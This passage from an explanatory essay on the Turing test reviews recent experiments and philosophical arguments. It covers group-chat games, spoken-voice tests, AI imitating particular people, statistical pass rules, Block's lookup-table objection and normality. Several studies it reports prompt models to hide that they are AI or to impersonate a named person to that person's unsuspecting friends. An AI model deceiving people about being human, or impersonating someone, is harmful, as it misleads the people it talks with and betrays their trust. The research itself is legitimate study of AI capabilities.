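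Zhang and colleagues also ran live two-witness games on a phone app, with limits of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. Interrogators identified GPT-3.5 correctly in every game, whereas people who read finished conversations had done only a little better than chance. The difference may not be due to live questioning alone, because the earlier conversations had set topics and nobody in them was trying to expose a machine. Interrogators in the live games could also recognize GPT-3.5 when it refused a question, replied at the wrong speed or wrote too much.

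A follow-up with 188 games used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards switched off. Interrogators were no longer perfect, though their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. The earlier perfect score is therefore better evidence about GPT-3.5 as a witness than about live questioning in general.

### Why machines are sometimes terrible interrogators

Machine interrogators have scored around 90% in some experiments and below 50% in others. Much of the difference comes from whether they have to choose between two witnesses. A machine that judges one witness at a time can score badly because it favours one answer, as GPT-4o did. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models judged recorded speech and averaged 45%, against 73% for people. Several models called most of the dialogues human, and one called most of them machine.

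*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported in October that seven chatbots acting as interrogators identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The same problem may explain this result. A chatbot that nearly always answers "human" would produce a result like this even if AI participants seemed less human to it than people did. To check this, we would need to know how many AI participants there were and how often the chatbots mistook humans for machines.

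A machine judge's accuracy also depends on its preparation. A trained classifier has seen labelled examples, while a chatbot usually starts with only an instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged conversations poorly when given no example, but did better than chance when given one. Newer models also tend to do better without special training, as GPT-5.5 did compared with GPT-3.5 on the same transcripts, though there are exceptions.

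Machine interrogators differ in the evidence they use. GPTZero uses the statistics of the text, which slang doesn't hide, so it can detect a model with a persona, but it does poorly on ELIZA. Large language models use the content of the conversation and identify ELIZA easily, but a convincing persona misleads them much as it misleads people. Combining the two methods would be an obvious next step.

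None of these machine interrogators asked its own questions. The missing experiment is one in which a language model questions two live witnesses and a second copy of that model reads the transcripts. By Schnell's argument, choosing the questions can't make an ideal interrogator less accurate, because it could always ask the same ones as before. A real model might still choose badly, and comparing both copies' accuracy with that of a model reading people's interrogations would show whether it did.

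## What if there are more players, spoken voices or one particular person to imitate?

In most Turing tests, one player asks the questions, the others answer in writing, and all of them are strangers. The machine's task changes if all the players join one conversation, if they speak aloud, or if the machine has to pass for someone the interrogator knows.

### Two humans looking for each other

In *The Turing Game*, two people and a chatbot share one text chat, with no interrogator. Each person tries to work out which of the other two is the machine, and can vote at any time. The humans win only if both vote correctly. The designers launched it at the Ars Electronica Festival in Austria in September 2024 and reported early results in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

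Humans won 76% of the games that had a winner, and the bots won 24%. One wrong vote is enough for a bot to beat both humans, so the 24% isn't comparable with a win rate in a two-witness test. Two people guessing at random would both be right only a quarter of the time, so a bot that nobody could tell from a human would win 75% of its games. Between 12% and 24% of the individual votes must have been wrong. The share would be 12% if the two humans were never wrong in the same game, and 24% if they were always wrong together.

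These figures leave out the quarter of all games in which a human gave up. If people gave up because they couldn't decide, the 76% overstates how well the humans did. The published totals omit another 12% of games without explanation.

A shared chat lets humans help each other. One can pick up the other's joke, or the two can discuss the third player's strange reply. But they have no private channel, so the machine reads everything they type, unlike in Jones and Bergen's two-witness test. The Turing Game's designers told one bot to play James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan, and to match the length and style of the other players' messages. With two humans' messages to copy, it didn't have to guess how a human would type. A bot can also side with one human against the other.

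Nobody has measured whether the cooperation or the copying matters more. That would require running the same bots in an ordinary two-witness test, or in a group chat where they see only messages addressed to them.

The designers also want skilled players to count for more than Turing's "average" interrogator. They score each player on recent wins and losses, and give a game more weight if both humans have good records. This weighting cut the win rate of one bot, AllTalker, from 25% to 12%. Some of the drop may be an artefact of the weighting. Players earn good records by beating these same bots, so the weighting favours games that the bots lost, unless the scores come only from earlier games.

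### A hotel where everybody judges

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues made the machines judges too. They put 17 people and 19 chatbots, running on four fairly small language models, in online rooms of four under the names A, B, C and D. The players weren't told how many of the four were human. They chatted about anything for three minutes, and then each player, human or machine, named those they judged to be human.

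People were 72% accurate and the chatbots were 47% accurate, partly because the chatbots called too many players human. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else. Random guessing would achieve this one time in eight. But only half of the players whom people named as human were human, which is hard to reconcile with 72% of the answers being fully correct.

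The numbers make more sense if 72% is the share of individual players that people classified correctly. In that case, about 28% of the players they judged were human, and someone who called every player a machine would also have scored 72%. People could still tell the two groups apart. They recognised 66% of the humans and, on this reading, mistook about 25% of the machines for humans, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. To pass this kind of test, a machine would have to be judged human as often as the humans were, and these machines fell well short.

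The machines sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the humans, and their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' average of 5.3 words. Humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. People were least accurate against Qwen2.5-14B (64%), the model whose spelling was closest to theirs, and most accurate against gpt-oss-20b (74%), which made the fewest spelling mistakes. Four models are too few to show that spelling was the reason. When machines write most of the messages, the humans are also harder to identify, because they leave only a handful of five-word messages to judge them by. A bot with James's instructions to match the others would presumably have written less.

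In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write whole Reddit discussions, playing every user. They showed 203 people each invented discussion next to a real one on the same topic. People picked the real one 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. In this test, the model only has to write a believable discussion. It never has to answer a human who is trying to detect it, which is the hard part of the Turing Game.

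### Voices

Speech contains cues that text lacks, such as rhythm, pitch and breathing. *Human or Machine?* tested nine systems that listen to speech and answer in speech. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded 20- to 60-second conversations with them in a studio, in English or Chinese. Each conversation began with a set line, such as a question to a friend about a holiday in Europe. The researchers usually gave the system a human role and told it not to mention its identity. Players of an online game then listened to the recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine.

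The listeners couldn't ask anything, and the volunteers weren't trying to expose the machine. This was therefore a one-witness test with displaced interrogators. The table gives the share of "human" verdicts.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 70% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | – |
| Doubao Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 20% | 21% |
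| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK Spark | – | 14% |
| Nari Dia, reading a script | 38% | – |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 26% | 37% |

None of the nine systems came close to the human speakers. Each figure is based on only about 60 verdicts on average, so the order of the systems is unreliable, but the gap between them and the humans is far too large to be chance. Kimi's 31% in English, against 87% for humans, gives a d′ of about 1.6, which implies that it would win only about 13% of games if listeners compared it directly with a human voice. GPT-4o's lower score in Chinese implies a higher win rate, about 19%, because listeners to Chinese were also more doubtful about the humans.

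The systems failed even though the researchers had made the test easier for them. The researchers threw out recordings in which a system identified itself as an AI or answered in the wrong language, and evened out the pauses so that slow replies wouldn't give a system away. They also dropped many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because the machines couldn't do that.

The last two rows of the table are programs that read prepared dialogues aloud. They did better than most of the systems that had to hold a conversation, and the researchers conclude that voice quality isn't the only problem. That may be right, but both speakers in the scripted recordings were synthetic. In the other recordings, listeners heard a real human voice seconds before the machine's, which makes an artificial voice easier to notice.

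To find out what was wrong, 36 graduate students rated the recordings on 18 features. The machines did almost as well as people at remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did badly on the sound of the speech. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They also sounded emotionally flat, formal and too eager to please. When a volunteer mentioned a plan to spend five days in Korea, one machine replied, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

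Three experts who knew which speakers were machines revised 29% of these ratings, by an average of two points on a five-point scale, and could easily have exaggerated the differences they expected. The ratings also don't show which features the listeners relied on. Listeners who knew AI well were more accurate than those who knew it least (79% against 64%), so listeners can probably learn some of the cues.

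A live interrogator could interrupt, ask the witness to whisper, or notice a delay before each answer, so these systems would probably have done even worse in a real conversation. But they date from 2024 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

### Passing for a friend

A machine that only has to pass for a human can adopt a persona that is easy to imitate, such as Jones and Bergen's 19-year-old who isn't trying very hard. Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game removes that choice. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with a *target*, who behaves normally, and an *impersonator*, who pretends to be the target. All three know one another and share one chat room.

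After running the game with humans only, the researchers built a machine to imitate the paper's lead author, a 29-year-old Indonesian man who had lived in the United States for 12 years. He supplied 434,085 messages sent and received on six platforms, including Messenger, iMessage and Tinder, from 2013 to 2024. He had written about 39% of them. He also took a personality test, described his writing style and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 most relevant extracts and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the other material.

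Twenty of his friends played, all men who had known him for 2 to 13 years. Nobody told them that an AI was involved.

| The interrogator chose between | Machine chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The machine and a friend imitating the author | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| The machine and the author himself | 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. The machine may imitate the author better than his friends do, and may be less convincing than he is, but 30 games are too few to establish either.

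The second row allows a comparison close to Turing's from 1950, with a friend in place of the man who imitates a woman. Interrogators were wrong in 35% of games when the machine was the impersonator and in 43% of games with only humans. The difference could easily be chance, and the human games had different targets and interrogators. The author was also probably at a disadvantage because he answered two chats at once, while each copy of the machine answered one.

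The rules also protected the machine. Every game had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and players who asked unrelated personal questions forfeited the prize. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like what somebody had given the target for his birthday, which would have ended most games immediately. But a suspicious friend would check by asking about shared memories. The game therefore tests whether a machine can write and behave like a particular person more than whether it knows what that person knows.

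The machine mostly gave itself away by overdoing the imitation. It opened three messages with "Yo bruh" and kept using the same pair of emojis. One friend noticed that it typed "let's gooooo" too early, since the author usually saves that for the end of a conversation. Another called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back. The author won one game by mentioning New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party.

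Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with one witness at a time in *IMPersona*. Machines imitated 12 people in three-minute chats with 114 of those people's acquaintances, some on personal topics such as a favourite holiday. The acquaintances judged the real people to be human 71% of the time and the best machine 44% of the time. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.7 and a predicted win rate for the machine of about 32% with two witnesses, close to the 35% in Wellyanto and colleagues' game.

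That machine was a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which Shi and colleagues had trained further on the person's messages and given a searchable memory of the person's life. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, had a similar memory and a sample of the person's chats but no extra training, and it scored 25%. GPT-4o scored 5%. A page of instructions can be enough for a model to pass as a human, but these models needed training on a particular person's messages to sound like that person.

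Guo (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tested whether models could imitate one particular person. Several kinds of model wrote replies using more than ten years of a volunteer's private messages, and judges had to pick the reply that most plausibly came from the volunteer. The models failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did much better with strangers, who had less to compare the replies with.

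A machine can fail to pass for a particular person and still pass for a human. When Wellyanto and colleagues asked the 20 friends afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six said they had suspected it. Most of the others who rejected the machine presumably took it for another friend doing a poor impression. The friends had no reason to expect a machine, so this test was much easier for the machine than Turing's.

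### Adding a body

All of these tests keep the machine out of sight. Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the *Total Turing Test*, in which the interrogator can see it. The machine must do everything a person can do in the world, including seeing, handling objects and moving around, and people must be unable to tell its behaviour from a human's. It would need to be a robot, and the interrogator could test a claim that it can ride a bicycle by bringing one.

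Turing had ruled out demonstrations of physical abilities, but Harnad thought it was a mistake to separate these from intellectual abilities. He reasoned that people's words are connected to things they can recognise and use, and that a machine that only exchanges text might have no such connection. Passing a test of both kinds of ability would require far more than conversation. The test would also be much harder to arrange, because a typed game hides the players' bodies, while here the interrogator would have to judge how the players behave without letting their appearance decide the result.

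## What score counts as a pass?

However researchers arrange the game, they end up with a score and have to decide whether it is good enough. They have used four main rules:

- The 30% rule: the machine wins more than 30% of its games.
- The chance rule: interrogators identify the machine no more accurately than they would by guessing.
- The human-baseline rule: interrogators judge the machine human at least as often as they judge real humans human.
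- The man-woman rule: interrogators go wrong at least as often with the machine as they do when a man imitates a woman.

The human-baseline rule matters mainly in one-witness tests. With two witnesses and a forced choice, the human wins every game the machine loses, so the machine matches the human by winning half the games, which is also what the chance rule requires. With one witness, a machine can score 50% and still fall short of the humans, as GPT-4 did in 2024. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4o the same prompt and recruited undergraduates, the machine scored 77% and the humans 71%, so it passed under both rules.

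### Is 30% a pass mark or a prediction?

The 30% rule comes from Turing's forecast of 70 per cent accuracy on page 442, and there is some support in the text for using it as a pass mark. Just before the forecast, Turing asks whether a computer could "play satisfactorily the part of A", and he offers the forecast as his opinion on this "more accurate form of the question". He also predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", so he seems to have regarded play of about this standard as impressive. Warwick and Shah, who used the rule for Eugene Goostman, could fairly say that Turing gave no other figure for playing well.

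But Turing introduces the passage as an account of "my own beliefs" and ends it by defending the usefulness of conjectures. A prediction that a party will win 30% of the vote in 2050 is not a claim that 30% wins an election. Temtsin and colleagues call the 30% rule a misinterpretation, and Rahimov and colleagues note that Turing set no strict numerical threshold. Their reading is better supported. Turing had already said, on page 434, that the machine's results should be compared with those of men playing the same role. That comparison would give a 30% pass mark only if men won 30% of their games, and at Canterbury they won 57%.

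The 30% rule is also very lenient. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games against Jones and Bergen's paid workers, and two more wins would have put it above 30%. A weak program can also pass by luck. One that would win 25% of its games in the long run has about a one in five chance of winning at least 10 of 30, and the 2014 contest had five programs, which made it more likely that at least one would pass this way.

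Turing's figure is still useful as a forecast, because it shows how far off he was. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games in 2025, so his prediction came true about 25 years late.

### How too few games can produce a pass

The chance rule sets a much higher threshold, 50%, but in practice researchers pass a machine unless its win rate is *significantly* below that. The usual standard counts a win rate as significantly below 50% if a machine that truly won half its games would do that badly less than 5% of the time. In a short series, such a machine could easily do badly by chance, so even a poor score isn't significant. The table shows the fewest wins a machine needs to pass.

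| Games | Fewest wins that pass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 100 | 42 | 42% |
| 400 | 184 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 474 | 47% |

With 20 games, the chance rule is about as lenient as the 30% rule. It therefore gives a researcher who wants a machine to pass a reason to run as few games as possible, when a good rule would encourage running more.

Llama's result against the students in Jones and Bergen's test is a good example. Llama won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The 95% confidence interval is

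0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 ÷ 108) = 0.454 ± 0.094

or about 36% to 55%. This range includes 50%, so Llama passed. It also includes 40%, which would mean that students beat the machine in three games out of five.

Suppose that Llama's true win rate against students is 45%. To have an 80% chance of finding that this is below 50%, a researcher needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)]² ≈ 620 games

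The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level in a one-sided test. The test is one-sided because only a rate below 50% counts against the machine. The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 108 games, that chance is only about 27%, so a machine with this disadvantage would usually pass. Detecting a bigger disadvantage takes far fewer games, about 150 if the true rate were 40%.

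The number of games also affected the result for GPT-4.5 without a persona, which won 32 of 76 games (42%) against the paid workers. This was not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09), so it met the rule in that group. If it had played 147 games against the workers, as the version with a persona did, and still won 42%, it would have failed (p = 0.03). Jones and Bergen sensibly don't claim that it passed, because it did significantly worse than chance against the students.

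Wellyanto and colleagues tested an imitation of their lead author, which won 7 of 20 games against him. They are similarly careful not to treat this as a pass, and say that being indistinguishable from him would be a separate claim.

Zhao and colleagues collected 960 judgements per task, enough to give them about an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of only 54%. Each person judged one pair, so a careless interrogator could affect only one judgement.

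### Why ELIZA takes part

A machine can also score 50% because the interrogators aren't trying. If they all picked at random, every machine would win about half its games, however bad it was, even over thousands of games. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA and letting no other machine pass unless ELIZA won significantly less than half its games. If ELIZA had won half, Llama's 45% would not have been evidence that it could pass as human.

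ELIZA is a fairly crude control, though. Catching it shows that interrogators can notice a big difference, but the experiment might still miss the small disadvantage of a machine that truly wins 45% of its games. ELIZA also fails by losing track of what people are talking about, which modern language models rarely do. GPT-4o without a persona was a more relevant control because it is a language model, and interrogators usually caught it too. An even better check would be to add a machine that had won about 40% of its games in earlier tests and see whether the new experiment could detect that it was worse than a human.

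The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* had no weak program, and its 17 correct and 16 wrong verdicts are what guessing would produce. But indirect evidence suggests the interrogators weren't guessing. Those who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were wrong in 15 of 17 decided cases, and 17 coin tosses would split that unevenly only about once in 400 tries. They had noticed a real difference between the witnesses but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

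### Making the machine prove it

ELIZA doesn't solve the problem of small samples. The usual remedy is an *equivalence test*, which requires whoever says that the machine matches a human to prove it. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 10 percentage points, the machine passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its win rate lies between 40% and 60%. (The interval is 90% because this amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.) A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes passing harder.

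A researcher who only wants to know whether the machine does *worse* than a human can ignore the upper limit. The machine then passes if the whole interval lies above 40%. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test. The table shows the results of both tests, with a margin of 10 points, for machines that had a persona.

| Machine and interrogators | Wins | 90% interval | Shown to be within 10 points of 50%? | Shown to be no more than 10 points below 50%? |
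|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, students | 49 of 108 (45%) | 37% to 53% | No | No |
| Llama, paid workers | 90 of 139 (65%) | 58% to 71% | No | Yes |
| Llama, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 (56%) | 49% to 62% | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, students and workers | 185 of 254 (73%) | 68% to 77% | No | Yes |
| GPT-5, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 (59%) | 53% to 66% | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 16 of 33 (48%), without the undecided | 34% to 63% | No | No |

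None of these results shows that a machine and a human are equally convincing to within 10 points. GPT-4.5 did too well and is clearly outside that range, and the other results come from too few games or fall too close to a limit of the range. Four of the six do show that the machine was not much worse than a human, which is closer to what Turing asked. Llama's result against students and the Finnish result don't show this, although both counted as passes under the chance rule.

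The 10-point margin is only an illustration. A real experimenter would have to justify the margin and publish it before the first game, because anyone who has seen the results can choose one that suits them. Llama, for example, would pass both tests against the students with a margin of 13 points. Smaller margins also require more games. A machine with a true win rate of 50% needs about 215 games for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, and about 860 with a 5-point margin.

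### Can a machine score too high?

Rahimov and colleagues take any score above 50% as a sign of a faulty test. Jones and Bergen treat a score significantly above 50% as stronger evidence for the machine. They tested for it separately, though they said they knew of nobody who had proposed it as a requirement. A machine can score "not significantly below 50%" simply because the experiment was too small or the interrogators were guessing, but neither of these makes it likely to win significantly more than half its games.

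Even in a well-run test, a machine can be picked as the human more often than real people are and still be easy to distinguish from them. Suppose a machine uses slang in 90% of its games and humans use it in 40% of theirs. Interrogators think slang is a sign of a human, so if only one witness uses it, they pick that one. Otherwise they guess at random.

- Only the machine uses slang in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of games, and it wins all of them.
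- Only the human uses slang in 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of games, and the machine loses all of them.
- The coin decides the other 42%, and the machine wins half of those, or 21%.

Interrogators pick the machine as the human in 75% of games, but they would be right 75% of the time if they always picked the witness who didn't use slang.

A score of exactly 50% doesn't prove that the witnesses are indistinguishable either. If half the interrogators took slang as a sign of a human and the other half took it as a sign of a machine, their mistakes would cancel out and the machine would win half its games, even though slang would still be a useful clue. Something like this may have happened in Finland, where judgements based on language were mostly wrong and those based on what AI can and can't do were more often right than wrong.

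Before setting a pass rule, researchers need to decide whether they want to know how often interrogators pick the machine as the human or whether its conversation is the same as a person's. *Cultural Competence in Context* defines a pass as accuracy that does not differ significantly from chance in either direction. If that definition is taken literally, ChatGPT 5.2 would have failed by fooling 30 of the 36 interrogators, because their accuracy would have been significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by counting only a win rate below 50% as a failure.

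### The four rules applied to five machines

Some of these results need adjusting before the rules can be applied. Eugene Goostman's interrogators marked each witness separately, so the program can be compared with the humans. Six of the 30 called Eugene human, and 23 called the human witness human. Eugene fails the chance rule, because at least 20 of the 30 interrogators would have been right in a forced choice. Even if the other ten had all picked Eugene, its win rate would have been significantly below 50% (p = 0.049).

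For GPT-4, neither the 30% rule nor the chance rule strictly applies, because both assume a choice between two witnesses.

The three undecided interrogators in Finland had each still picked a witness, so ChatGPT 5.2 won between 16 and 19 of its 36 games.

The man-woman rule doesn't apply to any of the five, because none of the experiments included man-woman games.

| Machine | 30% rule | Chance rule | Human-baseline rule | Man-woman rule |
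|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman (2014) | Pass by the organisers' count (33%); fail if "unsure" doesn't count (20%) | Fail | Fail (20% against 77%) | Cannot apply |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Cannot apply: one witness | Cannot strictly apply; its 54% met the researchers' 50% mark | Fell short (54% against 67%), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.054) | Cannot apply |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | Pass (73%) | Pass | Pass: same as the chance rule | Cannot apply |
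| GPT-5 with a persona, 15 minutes | Pass (59%) | Pass | Pass: same as the chance rule | Cannot apply |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland | Pass (44% to 53%) | Pass, but with only 36 games | Pass: same as the chance rule | Cannot apply |

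## Does a pass show intelligence or something else?

A machine passes when enough interrogators pick it as the human. Drawing a conclusion about the machine itself requires a further argument, and Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass and what that would mean. The arguments rely on different parts of the procedure, so a change to the procedure that strengthens one argument can ruin another.

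### Turing's case for intelligence

On page 435, Turing wrote that question and answer seems suitable for "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He never set out his reasoning in steps, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. An interrogator can ask about almost anything and can follow up an answer that sounds hollow.
2. A machine that keeps answering well under such questioning can do in words what a thinking person does.
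3. We have no better grounds than this for saying that other people think.
4. We should therefore say that the machine thinks too.

The argument that a pass shows intelligence depends on open subjects, live questioning and enough time. It doesn't require a second witness, and Turing's own example, an oral examination about a sonnet, has only one. The early Loebner contests undermined the argument by limiting conversations to set topics.

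Geoffrey Jefferson demanded a sonnet written from real emotion as proof that a machine thinks. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He said that in practice people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that consciousness was somewhat mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

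Turing did not offer the test as a definition of thinking. In 1952 he said that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head. Proudfoot's encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test* (2024) accordingly treats a good performance as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that fails might still think.

Philosophers disagree about why good answers should count as a sign of intelligence. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing’s Test and the Philosophical Implications*, compares three explanations. For a behaviourist, intelligence is just intelligent behaviour. The philosopher James Moor takes good answers as evidence of inner processes that we can't observe, which is also why we believe that other people think. Proudfoot herself compares intelligence to colour. On one theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in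 normal conditions. In her view, a computer similarly thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an open imitation game.

She argues that only her explanation makes sense of the game's design, since a behaviourist could simply give the machine a set of tasks, with no deception and no human competitor. But a behaviourist could use the competitor's answers to show what the machine has to match. Her explanation also has a gap, because it depends on the machine appearing *intelligent*, while interrogators have to say which witness is *human*. The two questions may have seemed much the same in 1950, but they differed when an interrogator correctly picked a witness as human for not knowing something "any AI should know".

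### People see minds in simple programs

People tend to credit even very simple programs with understanding and feelings, a habit known as the *ELIZA effect*. If interrogators do this, their verdicts are poor evidence about the machine. Proudfoot (2011), in *Anthropomorphism and AI*, calls this the "forensic problem of anthropomorphism" and argues that Turing's game solves it.

Proudfoot's *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013) gives two reasons why the two-witness test limits the effect of interrogators imagining a mind in the machine. First, this habit makes them less accurate, so the game gives them a reason to resist it. Second, the machine competes with a human who benefits from the same habit. If an interrogator finds every witness a little more human than the evidence warrants, the bias makes no difference to a choice between two. With only one witness, it could be enough to change the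 verdict from "machine" to "human". Proudfoot's reply therefore defends the two-witness test but does little for the one-witness version.

A human competitor also corrects only for a bias that helps both witnesses equally. Jones and Bergen regard ELIZA's wins as partial confirmation of the objection, but many of the people who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude to be an AI. They were relying on a false belief about machines, which a human competitor can't correct for.

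### Answers from a store

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block made the best-known objection to equating a pass with intelligence. He described a machine whose programmers have written down in advance every sensible conversation of a given length. The machine looks up whatever the interrogator has typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass only by retrieving sentences that other people wrote. If such a machine could pass without intelligence, passing can't be the same as being intelligent.

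Turing had considered a much smaller version, a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought that answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in his oral examination would rule out such a simple device.

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the store, because it needs a response for every possible sequence of messages, and the number of sequences grows so quickly with the length of the conversation. Even if the interrogator had just 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, which is far too few for open conversation, each extra turn would multiply the number of sequences by 1,000.

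| Messages from the interrogator | Replies needed | Storage at 100 characters each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 kilobytes |
| 4 | about 10¹² | 100 terabytes |
| 11 | about 10³³ | 10²³ terabytes |

An interrogator sent each witness about four messages in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and typically 11 in the 15-minute ones. A handful of large hard drives could hold the store for four messages, if anybody could write a trillion replies, but all the computers in the world couldn't hold the store for 11. The reply to Block therefore gets much stronger as the game gets longer. In very short games, a far smaller stock of prepared lines can fool some people, as Eugene Goostman showed.

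Block accepts that his machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible". Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass still has to deal with it, because a definition must hold in every possible case, including machines that nobody could build. But those who treat a pass as good evidence of intelligence can ignore it, just as a footprint is good evidence of a foot even though somebody could have carved it. Proudfoot limits her criterion to machines in the actual world for this reason. She finds support in the 1952 broadcast, where Max Newman described a routine that could play perfect chess if it had thousands of millions of years, and Turing agreed that time was the real difficulty.

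The computer scientist Drew McDermott answers the objection differently. He argues that a store of this kind could be "computationally equivalent to a very clever program indeed", which would make it less obvious that the machine lacks intelligence.

Language models compose their replies instead of looking them up as Block's machine does. The 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1 take up less than a terabyte at two bytes each, under a hundredth of the store Block's machine would need for four messages. That is too little for the model to be looking up whole conversations. Composing replies doesn't prove that the model thinks, but a critic needs an argument other than Block's to show that it doesn't.

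### Is the test too hard?

Other critics think the game is unfair to machines, because the human witness can win by being honest while the machine has to deceive and hide its knowledge. Jones and Bergen trace this objection to Robert French and to Ayse Saygin and colleagues, who published surveys of the debate in 2000.

This objection doesn't undermine Turing's main argument. Some machines that think will fail an unfairly hard test, but passing it is no less impressive. Failing it is only weak evidence that a machine can't think, as Turing had already conceded.

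Scores on the test may not rise with intelligence. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but the model was the same, so the extra wins can't have come from greater general intelligence. Collins's essay on AI in everyday life quotes the philosopher Markus Pantsar, who finds it puzzling that intelligence should have anything to do with deception.

A decent reply to Pantsar is that fooling a suspicious person takes social intelligence, because the witness has to work out what that person expects and avoid it. But the more of this strategy the persona prompt supplies, the less a pass shows about the model's own social intelligence.

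The game would be fairer if both witnesses had to pretend. Jones and Bergen note that some passages in Turing's article suggest a game in which a man and a machine both pose as women. The human would then lose the advantage of answering honestly, and the interrogator's task would probably be harder.

### Like a human, or like a normal one

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures likeness to humans and isn't a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away, so a test of likeness to humans was also a test of intelligence. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, and people now look for other differences. The argument for this reading is that if interrogators compare a human with a machine and can't pick out the human, the machine's conversation must be as humanlike as the human's, at least by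 the interrogators' standards. This argument requires a second witness or a human baseline, but the questions don't have to be difficult.

In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that the machine has to imitate *normal* human behaviour, including normal mistakes, because "human" alone is still too broad. A chess grandmaster and a brilliant poet are human, but a machine that imitated either would arouse suspicion. People aim for perfect spelling but rarely achieve it, so a machine that always spells perfectly shows what Kabbach calls "artificial smartness".

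Kabbach also reads Turing's "average interrogator" as a statistical average, not a particular person. The experimenter pools the verdicts of many people, whose ideas of what is normal may differ a lot. On this reading, the test requires many interrogators who share a culture with the human witnesses. The result also depends on whose verdicts the experimenter pools. Jones and Bergen's students and paid workers gave different answers about Llama, and there is no reason to treat either group as more average than the other.

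Kabbach argues that language models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass, because companies build them to be correct and nobody needs a machine that makes mistakes. GPT-4.5 did pass, but only when instructed to act more ordinary, which fits the argument quite well. Kabbach allows that developers could train models to make the right mistakes, but Jones found with spelling that those mistakes are hard to choose.

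Normality could also explain how a machine can beat real people 73% of the time. If interrogators always picked the witness who seemed closer to the average person, an exactly average machine would win nearly every game, because almost every human is unusual in some way. Kabbach doesn't make this argument.

The weakness of this reading is that interrogators may be wrong about what is normal for a human or a machine, as the Finnish interrogators were about slang. The human witnesses may not behave normally either. Kabbach points out that the game encourages them, like the machine, to act as they think a normal person should.

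### Membership of a group

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen argue that a pass shows credible membership of a particular social world. They base this on games in which sociologists ask outsiders to pass as insiders. Insiders can test a stranger using knowledge of their group that they have never written down. A machine that satisfies them has shown some of an insider's competence. Segersven and Henttonen think critics who dismiss this as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes.

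For this to work, the interrogator and the human witness must both belong to the group, and the interrogator has to use that membership to ask good questions. A pass among Finns wouldn't show that the machine could pass among Finnish nurses or rock climbers.

The Finnish result supports this reading less well than its authors suggest. They acknowledge that the outcome depends partly on how well interrogators understand AI, so the machine may have won partly because interrogators wrongly thought that AI can't write slang. It did write convincing colloquial Finnish, which is part of belonging, but few interrogators seem to have tested much else that only a Finn would know.

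### Standing in for a person

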